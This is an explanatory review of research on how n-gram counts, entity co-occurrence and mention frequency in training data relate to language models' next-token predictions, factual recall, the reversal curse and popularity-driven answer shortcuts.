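These figures measure how well counts predict text, not how well they predict a model's output. When Llama-2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, gave the actual next token a very low probability, infini-gram still predicted it more than 20 per cent of the time. The team also took a weighted average of the two models' probabilities, which lowered the largest Llama-2 model's perplexity on the Pile's test set from 4.65 to 3.95. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, so a perfect model would score 1.

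Some of that gain may come from documents that Llama-2 never trained on. But GPT-J, an older model that did train on the Pile, also improved with counts from the Pile alone, from 6.51 to 5.85, so it had not learned all the useful counts in its own training data. *The COUNT* (2026) describes a model that takes advantage of such gaps by receiving the most frequent continuations of the preceding tokens as an extra input. Adding counts is less helpful when a model writes freely. In preliminary experiments by Liu and colleagues, infini-gram sometimes proposed irrelevant words, and the text then went off topic.

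### Text the model has already seen

A more direct test compares a model's probabilities with exact counts for contexts from its own training corpus. Izzo (2026) did this in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* for Pythia, a family of research models trained on the Pile. The tested models had 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

Izzo measured disagreement by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose "rain" followed a context 75 per cent of the time and "snow" the other 25 per cent. A model that assigned them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would be at a distance of (0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.15. For 20 per cent of the sampled contexts, the distance was at most 0.0056, which is almost perfect agreement. For the rest, it ranged up to almost complete disagreement. Agreement generally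 improved with model size and further training.

Izzo deliberately included many short and frequent contexts, so the 20 per cent is not a share of ordinary text. Most contexts in a random sample would occur only once in the corpus, so the counts would give a single next token a probability of 1.

Random variation in training accounts for some of the disagreement between models and counts. Izzo compared models trained on the same corpus in different orders and from different random starting values. The smallest models differed more from each other than from the counts. But the larger ones were closer to each other than to the counts, so they seem to have learned something in common that the counts don't capture.

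Models also did badly on some very frequent contexts, those with many possible continuations, even though frequent contexts provide the most data. This is possibly because a model seldom has to predict from a short context alone. "The" appears millions of times in the training data, but nearly always with other words before it. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, found that a model restricted to one token of context during training came much closer to the bigram counts than a normal model did.

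### Rules chosen after the prediction

Most of Nguyen's study concerns new text, where the full context rarely appears in the corpus. Nguyen defined several hundred n-gram rules, each using up to seven preceding tokens. A rule can keep a token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token.

In the toy corpus, "dog chased the" is followed by "cat" or "ball", each with probability 1/2. If a wildcard replaces "dog", the counts also include "cat chased the mouse", so "mouse", "cat" and "ball" each have probability 1/3. The wildcard is a crude way to ignore a word that makes little difference.

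For each prediction, Nguyen searched for the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, the closest rule had the same top prediction as a 160-million-parameter model 79 per cent of the time. On Wikipedia, the figure was 68 per cent for a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

These results show how well the rules describe the model's predictions more than how well they forecast them, because choosing the rule requires the model's output. Two rules, "always heads" and "always tails", can describe every coin toss perfectly if someone chooses between them after each toss. Nguyen also tested a single backoff rule, fixed in advance, that used up to seven tokens of context. It agreed with the model on only 56.7 per cent of predictions on TinyStories and 43.9 per cent on Wikipedia.

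The n-gram rules are still more informative than the coin rules. As Nguyen allowed more context, the best rule's full set of probabilities moved closer to the model's. On TinyStories, the average total variation distance fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven. Rules that each put all their probability on one word could not have done this. But Nguyen calls the rules descriptive because they don't explain why one rule fits in one context and another fits elsewhere, and much of what the model has learned may be which rule to use in each context.

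In a result closer to forecasting, Nguyen also found that when five models trained on the same stories in different orders made nearly the same prediction, some n-gram rule usually fitted it well, even if the context was rare.

### Three predictors over the course of training

How well counts describe a model also depends on how long it has trained. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained five small models and sampled their output during training. After 100 training steps, 99.8 per cent of the tokens were "the", commas or full stops. After 1,000 steps, the models kept repeating phrases such as "of the first". By 10,000 steps, they usually wrote coherent sentences. Their predictions were most similar to unigram probabilities at around step 1,000, and later to 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram probabilities, in that order.

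Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended this to 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. The models had from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on either the Pile or OpenWebText. Most were transformers, the design behind most current chatbots. The others were RWKV, a recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the text, and Mamba, which does something similar with different mathematics. The RWKV and Mamba models had at most 169 million parameters.

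The team took words from web sentences that were in neither training corpus and recorded the probability *p* that each checkpoint gave to the actual word. They then fitted a regression for each checkpoint:

log *p* = b₀ + b₁U + b₂F + b₃S + ε

U is the word's unigram log-probability, F is its 5-gram log-probability with stupid backoff, and S is its semantic similarity to the words before it. The b values are fitted weights and ε is the error. To calculate S, the team represented each word as a vector (a list of numbers), with related words close together, and compared the word's vector with the average vector of the preceding words. After "the doctor examined the", for example, "patient" should score higher than "carburettor".

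The measure of success is the variance explained, or R². It is the share of the variation in log *p* that the formula accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. All the models went through the same three phases:

| Phase | Weight of word frequency | Weight of 5-gram probability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises to its peak | Does not rise | Peaks at 86 to 98 per cent, depending on the model |
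| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply | Falls |
| 3 | Begins to level off | Begins to level off | Levels off in smaller models; stays above 50 per cent even in the largest |

Semantic similarity had some weight from early in training on. The variance explained was below half only up to step 32 for most models and step 128 for the smallest, when the models had barely begun to learn.

The 98 per cent figure comes from a stage of training when a model has learned little except which words are common. The models trained by Chang and colleagues were still repeating the phrase "of the first" at the corresponding stage.

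Explaining more than half of the variance also leaves room for large errors on any one word. If the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3 and R² is 0.5, the errors have a standard deviation of 3 × √0.5, or about 2.1. Since *e*²·¹ is about 8, the formula's probability would typically be too high or too low by a factor of about eight.

Still, this is a fairer test of counting than choosing a new rule for every prediction, because a single set of weights covered all the words for a given checkpoint. The weights worked almost equally well on words that Michaelov and colleagues left out when fitting them. Counts from the other corpus worked about as well as counts from the model's own training corpus. The formula therefore seems to capture general regularities of English and provides little evidence about the effects of a particular corpus.

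### What the formula leaves out

Some of the unexplained variance may come from sequences longer than five words, or from aspects of meaning that fixed word vectors miss. Some probably also comes from facts, grammatical links between distant words, and patterns within the prompt. Nguyen speculates that advanced models apply something like n-gram rules to categories of words, such as the animal words in the toy corpus, rather than to individual words.

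The unexplained part grows because the formula uses only how common the word is, the four words before it and a rough measure of the topic. A weak model uses little more than this, but a better model also uses the rest of the passage, which changes its predictions in ways the formula can't account for. The fit fell furthest in the largest Pythia models, when they were already outperforming smaller ones on benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues also report that benchmark scores rose mostly after the models had learned 5-grams.

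*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) likewise found that the correlation between Pythia's predictions and 5-gram scores from Wikipedia fell from 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. The 5-gram scores use only the last four words, so larger models differ more from them because they make better use of earlier words. Izzo found that larger models agree better with the counts, but in a different test, which used contexts from the training corpus and counted what followed the whole context. Larger models came closer to those counts because they memorize the corpus better.

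Even late in training, the models in the study by Michaelov and colleagues gave common words more probability than their 5-gram counts would justify. This bias is related to the errors models make in favour of likely text. All the models were base models, and the largest, with 12 billion parameters, is small by current standards. If the trend continues, the same formula would explain less of a current model's predictions.

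### Circuits that store word pairs

Researchers have also found parts of models that produce bigram predictions. A transformer processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, kept the parameters of trained models fixed and searched for a small subset that could imitate a bigram table with all the others set to zero. About 10 million parameters were enough, whatever the model's size, up to a billion parameters. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, the best subset's log-probabilities had a correlation of 0.987 with the bigram log-probabilities, compared with 0.632 for the whole model.

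Most of these parameters were in the first layer's feed-forward network, which makes sense because a bigram prediction needs only the current token. Finding such a subset is weak evidence by itself, since the same search also found less accurate bigram predictors in untrained models with random parameters. Better evidence is that removing the subset from a trained model badly damaged its predictions, even when the subset made up less than 0.2 per cent of the parameters.

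The subsets became most accurate more than 2,000 training steps after the whole model most closely resembled a bigram table. The model evidently keeps learning about word pairs while other parts of it increasingly adjust the final prediction. A model can therefore retain bigram statistics even when its output no longer follows them closely.

### Copying a pattern from the prompt

Other circuits follow statistics that are absent from the corpus. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in the prompt and A appears again, the head makes B more probable. Take the prompt "Teapot Smith sat down. Then Teapot", and treat each word as one token. The usual account of what happens next has three steps:

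1. In an early layer, an attention head copies information about each word to the position after it. The position of "Smith" now contains the information that the previous word was "Teapot".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current word, "Teapot", with this information at all the earlier positions. The position of "Smith" matches, so the head gives it most of its attention.
3. The head copies the word at that position, "Smith", and raises its probability as the next word.

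An induction head works much like a bigram model, but it takes its statistics from the prompt instead of the training corpus. Suppose a prompt begins with "Teapot Smith", ends with "Teapot", and doesn't use that word in between. The corpus presumably never contains "Teapot Smith", so the probability of "Smith" after "Teapot" is zero there. In the prompt, the probability is 1, because "Smith" follows the only earlier "Teapot". If the prompt began with "Teapot Jones" instead, the head would favour "Jones", even though the corpus would be the same.

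To test for induction heads, researchers give a model a sequence of random tokens, often 50, and then repeat it. Corpus counts don't help predict such a sequence, but induction heads can predict the second copy from the first.

The corpus still affects whether these heads develop. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) trained small models on artificial text. They controlled how often a word from earlier in the passage reappeared, and how often it was then followed by the same word as before. When 10 per cent of tokens were such reappearances, induction heads formed if the same word followed at least 30 per cent of the time, but not at 10 or 20 per cent. When the same word followed only 10 per cent of the time, the heads never formed, however often words reappeared.

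A measure of how much passages in the corpus repeat themselves can therefore predict that a model will learn to copy, but not what it will copy. The measure doesn't depend on any particular pair of words, and the heads that do the copying also work on pairs that the corpus never contained.

Induction heads may help to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters. For example, a prompt might give three words with their translations into an invented language, then a sentence to translate using them. Researchers disagree about how much of this ability comes from induction heads. According to Aoyama and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that these heads were mainly responsible, while Yin and Steinhardt found in 2025 that other heads are responsible when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

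Olsson and colleagues also found induction heads that copy more abstract patterns, such as a colour followed by an object. After "red chair, blue lamp, green", such a head could favour the names of objects even though "green" had not appeared before. Counting word pairs in the prompt would not produce that prediction, because the prompt repeats a pattern of categories rather than a particular pair of words.

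## How often a fact appears and whether the model knows it

Counts of word sequences are a poor guide to whether a model knows a fact, partly because the same fact can appear in hundreds of wordings. But nearly every statement that Dante was born in Florence contains both names, so the number of documents that mention both should be a better guide to whether a model has learned the fact.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, made the strongest case for this kind of counting. The long tail is the huge number of facts that each appear only a few times on the web. For each trivia question, a program identified an entity (a person, place or thing) in the question and another in the answer, then counted the training documents that mention both. This count is a rough measure of how often the fact appears. When the team read one such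 document for each of 300 questions, only 33 per cent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant.

Accuracy still rose steadily with the count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when 10 documents mentioned both entities and more than 55 per cent when 10,000 did. That is a gain of 30 points over three tenfold increases, or about 10 points for each. If the rise is even, then with *n* documents

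accuracy ≈ 15 + 10 log₁₀ *n* per cent.

On this curve, doubling the number of documents adds 3 percentage points to accuracy. That takes 10 more documents for a fact that has 10, but 5,000 more for a fact that has 5,000. The curve describes groups of questions better than single ones. For a question with 10,000 documents, it gives a 55 per cent chance of a correct answer, which barely helps predict whether the model will get that question right.

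People who could consult the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, and so did models when the prompt included the right Wikipedia paragraph. This suggests that rare questions aren't inherently harder. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned just one of them did not predict accuracy, so the fame of one entity doesn't explain the result either.

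Counts for the same questions are also strongly correlated across corpora. Among five corpora, including the Pile and C4, the rank correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Counts from a public corpus are therefore a reasonable substitute when a developer keeps its own corpus secret.

Kandpal and colleagues were pessimistic about rare facts. Larger models knew more of them, but the gains were so small that BLOOM would have needed 10¹⁵ parameters to do well by one estimate in the paper, and 10¹⁸ by another. Nobody has trained a model of either size, yet recent models have learned many rare facts.

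### What current models store and what they recall

Popularity still makes a difference. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list every fact they could about an entity, then compared the lists with the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. They measured precision, the share of a model's statements that these texts support, and recall, the share of the facts in the texts that the model's list covers. They measured popularity by the number of statements about the entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

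| Statements in Wikidata | GPT-5.4 recall | GPT-5.4 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 24.2% | 75.7% | 26.4% | 51.2% |
| 20 to 49 | 28.5% | 74.5% | 27.7% | 51.0% |
| 50 or more | 38.7% | 79.2% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-5.4 listed a smaller share of the facts about obscure entities than about popular ones, but what it did say about them was almost as reliable, so popularity predicts its omissions much better than its errors. DeepSeek V3.2 also made more errors about less popular entities. Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model, listed only 6 to 8 per cent of the facts in every popularity group.

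Some of the rise in recall may come from the prompt, which told the models to expect 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. Recall in this test also depends on how readily a model states facts. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, possibly because of safety training. Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 17.2 to 30.6 per cent with more reasoning effort, although its parameters, and so its stored knowledge, were the same.

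In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can recall it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, then asked it to continue the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The fact counted as encoded (stored) if most of the model's answers to either task were correct. It counted as known if, without the article, most of the model's answers to each of four questions were correct.

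By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without first thinking in writing. For the strongest models, encoding rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. Calderon and colleagues conclude that these models have stored most rare facts but have trouble retrieving them.

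The two definitions could produce much of that pattern by themselves. Suppose a model passes each test on a popular fact with probability 0.95 and each test on an obscure fact with probability 0.85, and the tests are independent. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tests for 99.8 per cent of popular facts and 97.8 per cent of obscure ones, a gap of 2 points. It would pass all four recall questions for 81 per cent of popular facts and 52 per cent of obscure ones, a gap of 29 points. Real tests of the same fact are not independent, which would make the effect smaller.

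The results with thinking are better evidence for the retrieval account. With thinking, models recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. They saw no new documents while thinking, so they must have recalled these facts or worked them out from others they had stored. The number of mentions therefore seems to affect both whether a model stores a fact and how easily it can retrieve it.

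### Frequent facts forgotten and rare ones learned

Counts based on names miss many mentions, because a page about the Buffalo Bills may call them "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) used software to label mentions of entities throughout the English Wikipedia, including pronouns and descriptions, and then trained 12 models with up to a billion parameters on the text. The number of passages that mention both the subject of a question and its answer was a better predictor of the models' accuracy than page views, the usual measure of popularity.

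They knew when each passage appeared in training, so they could also follow individual facts. They tested the largest model every 20,000 steps. It learned 8 per cent of the facts that had appeared only one to ten times and forgot 5.2 per cent of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. The number of times a fact appears therefore doesn't fully determine whether a model learns and keeps it.

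This qualifies the link between frequency and knowledge but doesn't reverse it. The model was more likely to learn frequent facts and also more likely to forget them, partly because it can forget only what it has learned. It may also have guessed some of the rare facts correctly, since a question about a person's religion or country has few plausible answers. The model learned most facts about religion between steps 60,000 and 80,000, but most facts about countries later, between steps 80,000 and 100,000.

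The wording of a mention may matter too. Among facts with more than ten mentions, those the model got right had a slightly larger share of mentions that named both entities, as in "Donald Trump" rather than "the 47th president" or "he". The difference was largest for facts with more than 1,000 mentions. This is a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing indirect mentions with names and retraining to test whether the wording is the cause.

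Frequency also predicted how easily a false statement in the prompt could change the model's answer. The team gave it prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether it continued with "Rome". The model was most likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the true answer had seldom appeared together in training.

### The reversal curse

A model that can name B as A's brother often can't name A as B's brother. The number of documents that mention both A and B can't predict this difference, because it is the same whichever name comes first.

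Lukas Berglund and colleagues described an extreme case in 2023, which they named the "reversal curse". Models they trained on invented facts of the form "A is B" failed to infer that B is A. This may be because learning to predict the next token in "A is B" makes B more probable after A but doesn't directly make A more probable after B. The five-sentence corpus has the same asymmetry, since "chased" always follows "dog" but "dog" never follows "chased".

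For real facts, the size of the gap depends on how famous each entity is. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) tested Ai2's OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, with yes-or-no questions about relations that work both ways, such as marriage. In one set of couples, one partner's name appeared at least 100,000 times in the training data and the other's at most about 1,000 times. The 32-billion-parameter model recognised 70.9 per cent of these marriages when the question began with the famous partner ("Is A married to B?") and 45.0 per cent when it began with the obscure one.

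When both partners were famous, the figures were 66.6 and 67.3 per cent, which is no real difference. For siblings, the gap shrank from 11 points to less than one as the obscure sibling became better known. The score counts "yes" answers to true statements, so the gap could also come from a general tendency to agree when a famous name comes first.

He and colleagues suspect that famous people are more often the subject of a sentence, so their names usually come first. If so, how often A comes before B would be a better statistic than how often they appear together. They also found the asymmetry in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, even though the corpus they used for counting may differ from the ones those models trained on.

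Calderon and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-5 and Gemini 3, found that newer models still answer reversed questions less well than direct ones. In their example, a model knows where Oasis played their first gig but can't say which band played its first gig at that club. In multiple choice, however, models recognised the right answer equally well in both directions, so they had learned the link between the two names. Thinking helped most with reversed questions and obscure facts, possibly because a model can write down a candidate, such as Oasis, and then check it in the direction it learned.

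### Removing the documents

All these results are correlations, except those from the experiments with invented facts. To test whether the documents cause correct answers, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They then deleted every document that mentioned both entities for any question in a sample, which removed about 30 per cent of the corpus, and trained another model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many such documents before the deletion. It changed little on questions that had few, most of which the first model had already got wrong.

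To avoid a second full training run, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, went back to early checkpoints of OLMo 2, replaced some of the documents that came next and resumed training for 150 or 500 steps. They tested facts that the original model first got right at the end of that stretch. In one version they replaced every document that mentioned both entities in a fact, and in another they replaced every document that mentioned either one.

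Replacing the documents that mentioned both entities lowered accuracy, so these documents help a model learn. But accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the type of fact. It fell to the baseline only when the team replaced every document that mentioned either entity, 17 to 44 per cent of the documents in that stretch. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either version, so the model had not become worse overall.

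The remaining accuracy doesn't show that the models could learn these facts without ever seeing the names together. They had already trained for at least 1,500 steps and may have learned part of each fact from earlier documents. They could also have combined information across documents, for example one that connects a person to a company and another that connects the company to a city. The experiment covers only early training and can't separate these explanations.

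For questions that can't be reduced to a pair of names, Nadkarni and colleagues used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. They replaced the 1,000 best matches for each question the model had just learned. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, this cut the accuracy of the smaller OLMo 2 model from 89.8 to 48.3 per cent, with a baseline of 25. Replacing documents chosen by a search method based on similar meaning cut accuracy less, to 59.4 per cent. Searching by shared words was therefore better at finding the documents that mattered, though neither method found all of them.

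At first, the models were better at working out which profession a "he" or "she" referred to when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for that job. The team also reduced this bias by swapping the pronouns in documents about those professions, which changed how often the words appeared together.

### Right answers with a count of zero

Models also answer some questions correctly when no sentence in the corpus seems to contain the fact. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, measured this with eight small models that they trained on Wikipedia. They counted the sentences that name both entities in a fact and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. They then fitted a formula for the probability of a correct answer after *x* such sentences:

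F(*x*) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀ / (1 + *x*)^α)

L₀ is the error that remains however often a fact appears, and x₀ sets the starting point. The exponent α describes how quickly a model learns from further sentences. The best fit had L₀ = 0 and x₀ = 0.88 for all the models, and the best model had α = 0.12. For that model, the formula gives:

| Sentences that name both entities | Probability of a correct answer |
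|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 9 | 33% |
| 99 | 49% |
| 999 | 62% |

The formula underestimates accuracy for the most frequent facts. The same model answered 85.4 per cent of questions correctly when both entities appeared together in at least 1,024 sentences, which is more than the formula gives even for 100,000 sentences.

At the other end of the curve, the probability starts at 12 per cent instead of zero. A counting error may explain part of this. If an article names the Boeing 747 in one sentence and its maker in the next, the program does not count the pair, but a model reads both sentences together.

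A model can also use a prior, which is an expectation based on similar cases. It may never have read where a certain Iranian poet was born, but it can still rule out Berlin if most of the Iranians in its training data were born in Iran. This is enough to answer a multiple-choice question correctly when only one of the five options is an Iranian city, but when all five are, the model has roughly a one-in-five chance of guessing right.

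A model can also infer an answer from related facts. If it has learned which country a town is in and which currency that country uses, it can work out which currency people in the town use. Calderon and colleagues found some facts that models could not complete from the article's text but answered correctly after thinking. They suggest that the models inferred or guessed these facts, though their test may also have missed facts that the models had stored.

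Christoph and colleagues' larger models outperformed the smaller ones mainly on facts with low or middling counts, and hardly at all on the most frequent ones. *LMEnt* found that size helped with facts that had at least 100 shared passages and made little difference below that. The test formats may explain this difference. Christoph and colleagues had models choose among options, where partial knowledge or a good prior can be enough, while the *LMEnt* models had to produce the answer.

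### Facts learned in another language

A fact that is missing from the text in one language may be common in another. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested whether a model can use facts it learned in one language to answer in another. They further trained a 572-million-parameter English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, along with some English to limit forgetting. They trained separate versions after removing different sets of Persian sentences about the subjects of 500 facts. They then had each version choose the right answer in Persian from five similar options.

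| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Without a random set of other sentences | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| None (English model only) | | 26.0% |

Removing random sentences did no harm, so the drop came from losing text about these subjects. Removing only the sentences that contained both names left much of the knowledge intact, probably because the model could still connect names in neighbouring sentences. Counting or removing facts one sentence at a time will miss this source of information.

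Mentioning a subject's name without the fact did not help. In another version, the team replaced the removed sentences with bland ones that named the subject but left out the fact, and accuracy fell further, to 28.0 per cent. Oji and colleagues suggest that the repeated sentences may have weakened what the model had learned in English, or that the repetition itself did harm.

Some knowledge transferred from English to Persian. With every Persian sentence about the subject removed, the model gave the right Persian answer for 39.9 per cent of the facts it knew in English and 24.4 per cent of those it didn't. In the English-only model, these figures were 27.5 and 24.1 per cent, so the known facts were not simply easier to guess. Still, most of what the model knew in English did not transfer. Transfer could be stronger between more similar languages or in larger models, since Persian and English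 have different scripts and this model was small.

How often a fact's subject appeared in the English text predicted whether the model also knew the fact in Persian. Among facts it knew in English, the model did little better than guessing in Persian when the subject appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and got about half right when it appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times. For subjects with more than a million English mentions, accuracy was 51 per cent without the Persian sentences and 82 per cent with them, so even a very high English count did not make up for missing Persian text.

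Subjects from the Persian-speaking world, such as historical figures, had a median of 284 mentions in the English text, compared with 196,000 for internationally known subjects. Of the facts the model knew in English, it answered 25.0 per cent correctly in Persian when the subject was Persian and 41.5 per cent when the subject was internationally known. When the team replaced the similar wrong options with random ones, the model did better on Persian subjects, with 55.2 per cent correct compared with 48.7 per cent for the others. A Persian name often reveals the answer when the other options have nothing to do with Iran.

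## When familiarity decides the answer

A model can answer wrongly even when it has learned the relevant facts, because it is biased towards a famous name or a likely sentence. How often something is mentioned in the training data may therefore affect how a model uses facts, as well as which ones it learns and recalls.

Comparisons are a simple way to test this. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, ask models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil covers 8.51 million square kilometres and France about 0.55 million, but France appears 211.5 million times in OLMo 2's training data and Brazil only 67.3 million times. A model could choose its answer in at least three ways:

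| Strategy | "France or Brazil, which is larger?" | "Brazil or France, which is larger?" | "France or Brazil, which is smaller?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the name with more mentions | France | France | France |
| Pick the name that comes first | France | Brazil | France |
| Recall both areas and compare them | Brazil | Brazil | France |

All three strategies give the right answer to the last question, so a correct answer doesn't show which strategy the model used. To tell them apart, researchers need to ask about each pair in both orders and include pairs in which the more famous item is the wrong answer.

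### Models that ignore their own numbers

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten sets of comparisons. These covered the populations of cities and countries, the heights of buildings and mountains, river lengths, stadium capacities, student numbers, social media followers, atomic numbers and the hotness of chilli peppers. They asked the models about each pair in six wordings and both orders, and asked separately for each item's number.

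Ranking each pair by the numbers a model gave was substantially more accurate than asking the model to compare the two items directly. On direct comparisons, the smallest models did barely better than guessing. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but were worse at direct comparisons.

The team examined three cues that might have misled the models. The first was the order of the names, and the second was popularity, measured by page views. The third was co-occurrence, measured by whether a name's word vector is closer to words like "longest" or to words like "shortest". Co-occurrence suggests that the Mystic River is longer than the Bega River, but the Mystic is 113 kilometres long and the Bega is 256.

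The more popular option is often the right answer, so it is hard to tell whether a model is relying on popularity or knowledge. The more popular of two countries had the larger population in 68 per cent of pairs. Among chemical elements, the more popular one had the higher atomic number in only 24 per cent of pairs, because light elements such as hydrogen and oxygen are better known.

Lehmann and colleagues therefore built a balanced set of questions. For each question, they recorded whether each of the three cues favoured the right answer and whether the model's own numbers did. These four yes-or-no features have 16 possible combinations, and the team took the same number of questions from each, so popularity carries no information about the other three features.

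Each feature's effect was measured by a risk ratio, which is the model's accuracy when the feature favours the right answer divided by its accuracy when it doesn't. For example, accuracies of 60 and 50 per cent give a ratio of 1.2.

| Feature | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of the names | Up to almost 2, in Qwen3 1.7B |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Co-occurrence | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | Around 1.5 in the largest models |

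Popularity had a consistent but modest effect. The strongest cue was the order of the two names, which does not depend on how often the corpus mentions either one.

The team also fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns weighted features into a probability, to predict each model's choices from the three cues alone. Suppose a model is asked whether the Mystic or the Bega is the longer river. The Mystic is more popular, but the model gives its length as 110 kilometres and the Bega's as 250. The popularity and co-occurrence cues then predict "Mystic", while the model's own numbers predict "Bega", so its answer indicates whether it followed the cues or the numbers.

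For the smallest models, the cues predicted choices better than the models' own numbers did. But the regression predicted only 59 to 70 per cent of a model's choices on average, where guessing would get about half.

For the larger models, the numbers predicted answers better than the cues did, especially when the numbers were reliable. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the two numbers were typically about 0.8 standard deviations further apart when the model followed them than when it followed the cues, compared with 0.04 in the smallest models. Numbers are safer to use when they are far apart, because even rough estimates then give the right order. This explains how a larger model can make better comparisons without having more accurate numbers.

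Letting the Qwen3 models reason in writing raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, and their answers agreed with their own numbers more often. The effects of all three cues became negligible in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions, but order still had a large effect in the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

In some cases the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers in its written reasoning to justify it. In others, the numbers changed when it reasoned. Asked directly, Qwen3 32B gave heights of 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 for Grand Colombier, whose true heights are 979 and 1,534 metres. When it reasoned about which was lower, it gave 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis. That choice counts as inconsistent with the heights it gave when asked directly, so the consistency score understates how much the reasoning helped.

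### How the shortcuts arise in training

To find out where such shortcuts come from, Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on about a billion tokens of text. Models this small don't learn to compare countries from ordinary text, so the team added sentences stating correct comparisons. Throughout training, they checked how well mention counts, order and the true values predicted the models' choices.

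| Share of added comparison sentences | Best predictor of the model's choices, in order |
|---|---|
| 0 or 0.01% | Mentions, then order |
| 0.1% | Mentions, then order, then true values |
| 1% | Mentions, then true values |

The influence of mentions peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000, regardless of how many comparison sentences the team added. With 1 per cent comparison sentences, the models also learned to compare countries that never appeared together in those sentences, so they had not just memorised the answers.

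The team then selected training text that mentions every country about equally often. The early preference for frequently mentioned countries became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. This is good evidence that uneven mention counts cause the preference, although selecting the text this way also changes its topics, since text that mentions Madagascar as often as the United States contains, for example, less American politics.

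OLMo 2 models, trained only on natural text, went through the phases in largely the same order. The team tested the 32-billion-parameter model on nine kinds of comparison, each in two directions, such as larger and smaller. After 9 billion training tokens, mention counts were the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of the 18 cases. These included eight of the nine cases where the correct answer was the smaller or earlier item, although the more frequently mentioned item is usually wrong in those cases. For country areas, true values became the best predictor after about 400 billion tokens. This took about a trillion tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model and never happened in the two smaller models.

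Even the 32-billion-parameter model kept using the shortcuts for some comparisons. At the end of this training, reversing the order of the names changed its answer for 13 per cent of country pairs, but for 37 per cent of university pairs when it was asked which university had more students.

### Famous wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions let researchers put famous names among the wrong options. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o suggest 20 wrong answers to each of several thousand trivia questions. They used Wikipedia page views to build versions of each question with more or less popular wrong options, and tested 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

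In the version meant to be hardest, all three wrong options are more popular than the right answer, so any error is a choice of a more popular option. This helps explain why the study found that 99.8 per cent of errors on questions whose answers the models knew were choices of a more popular option. The design also largely produces the reported correlation of −0.89 between being right and choosing a popular option.

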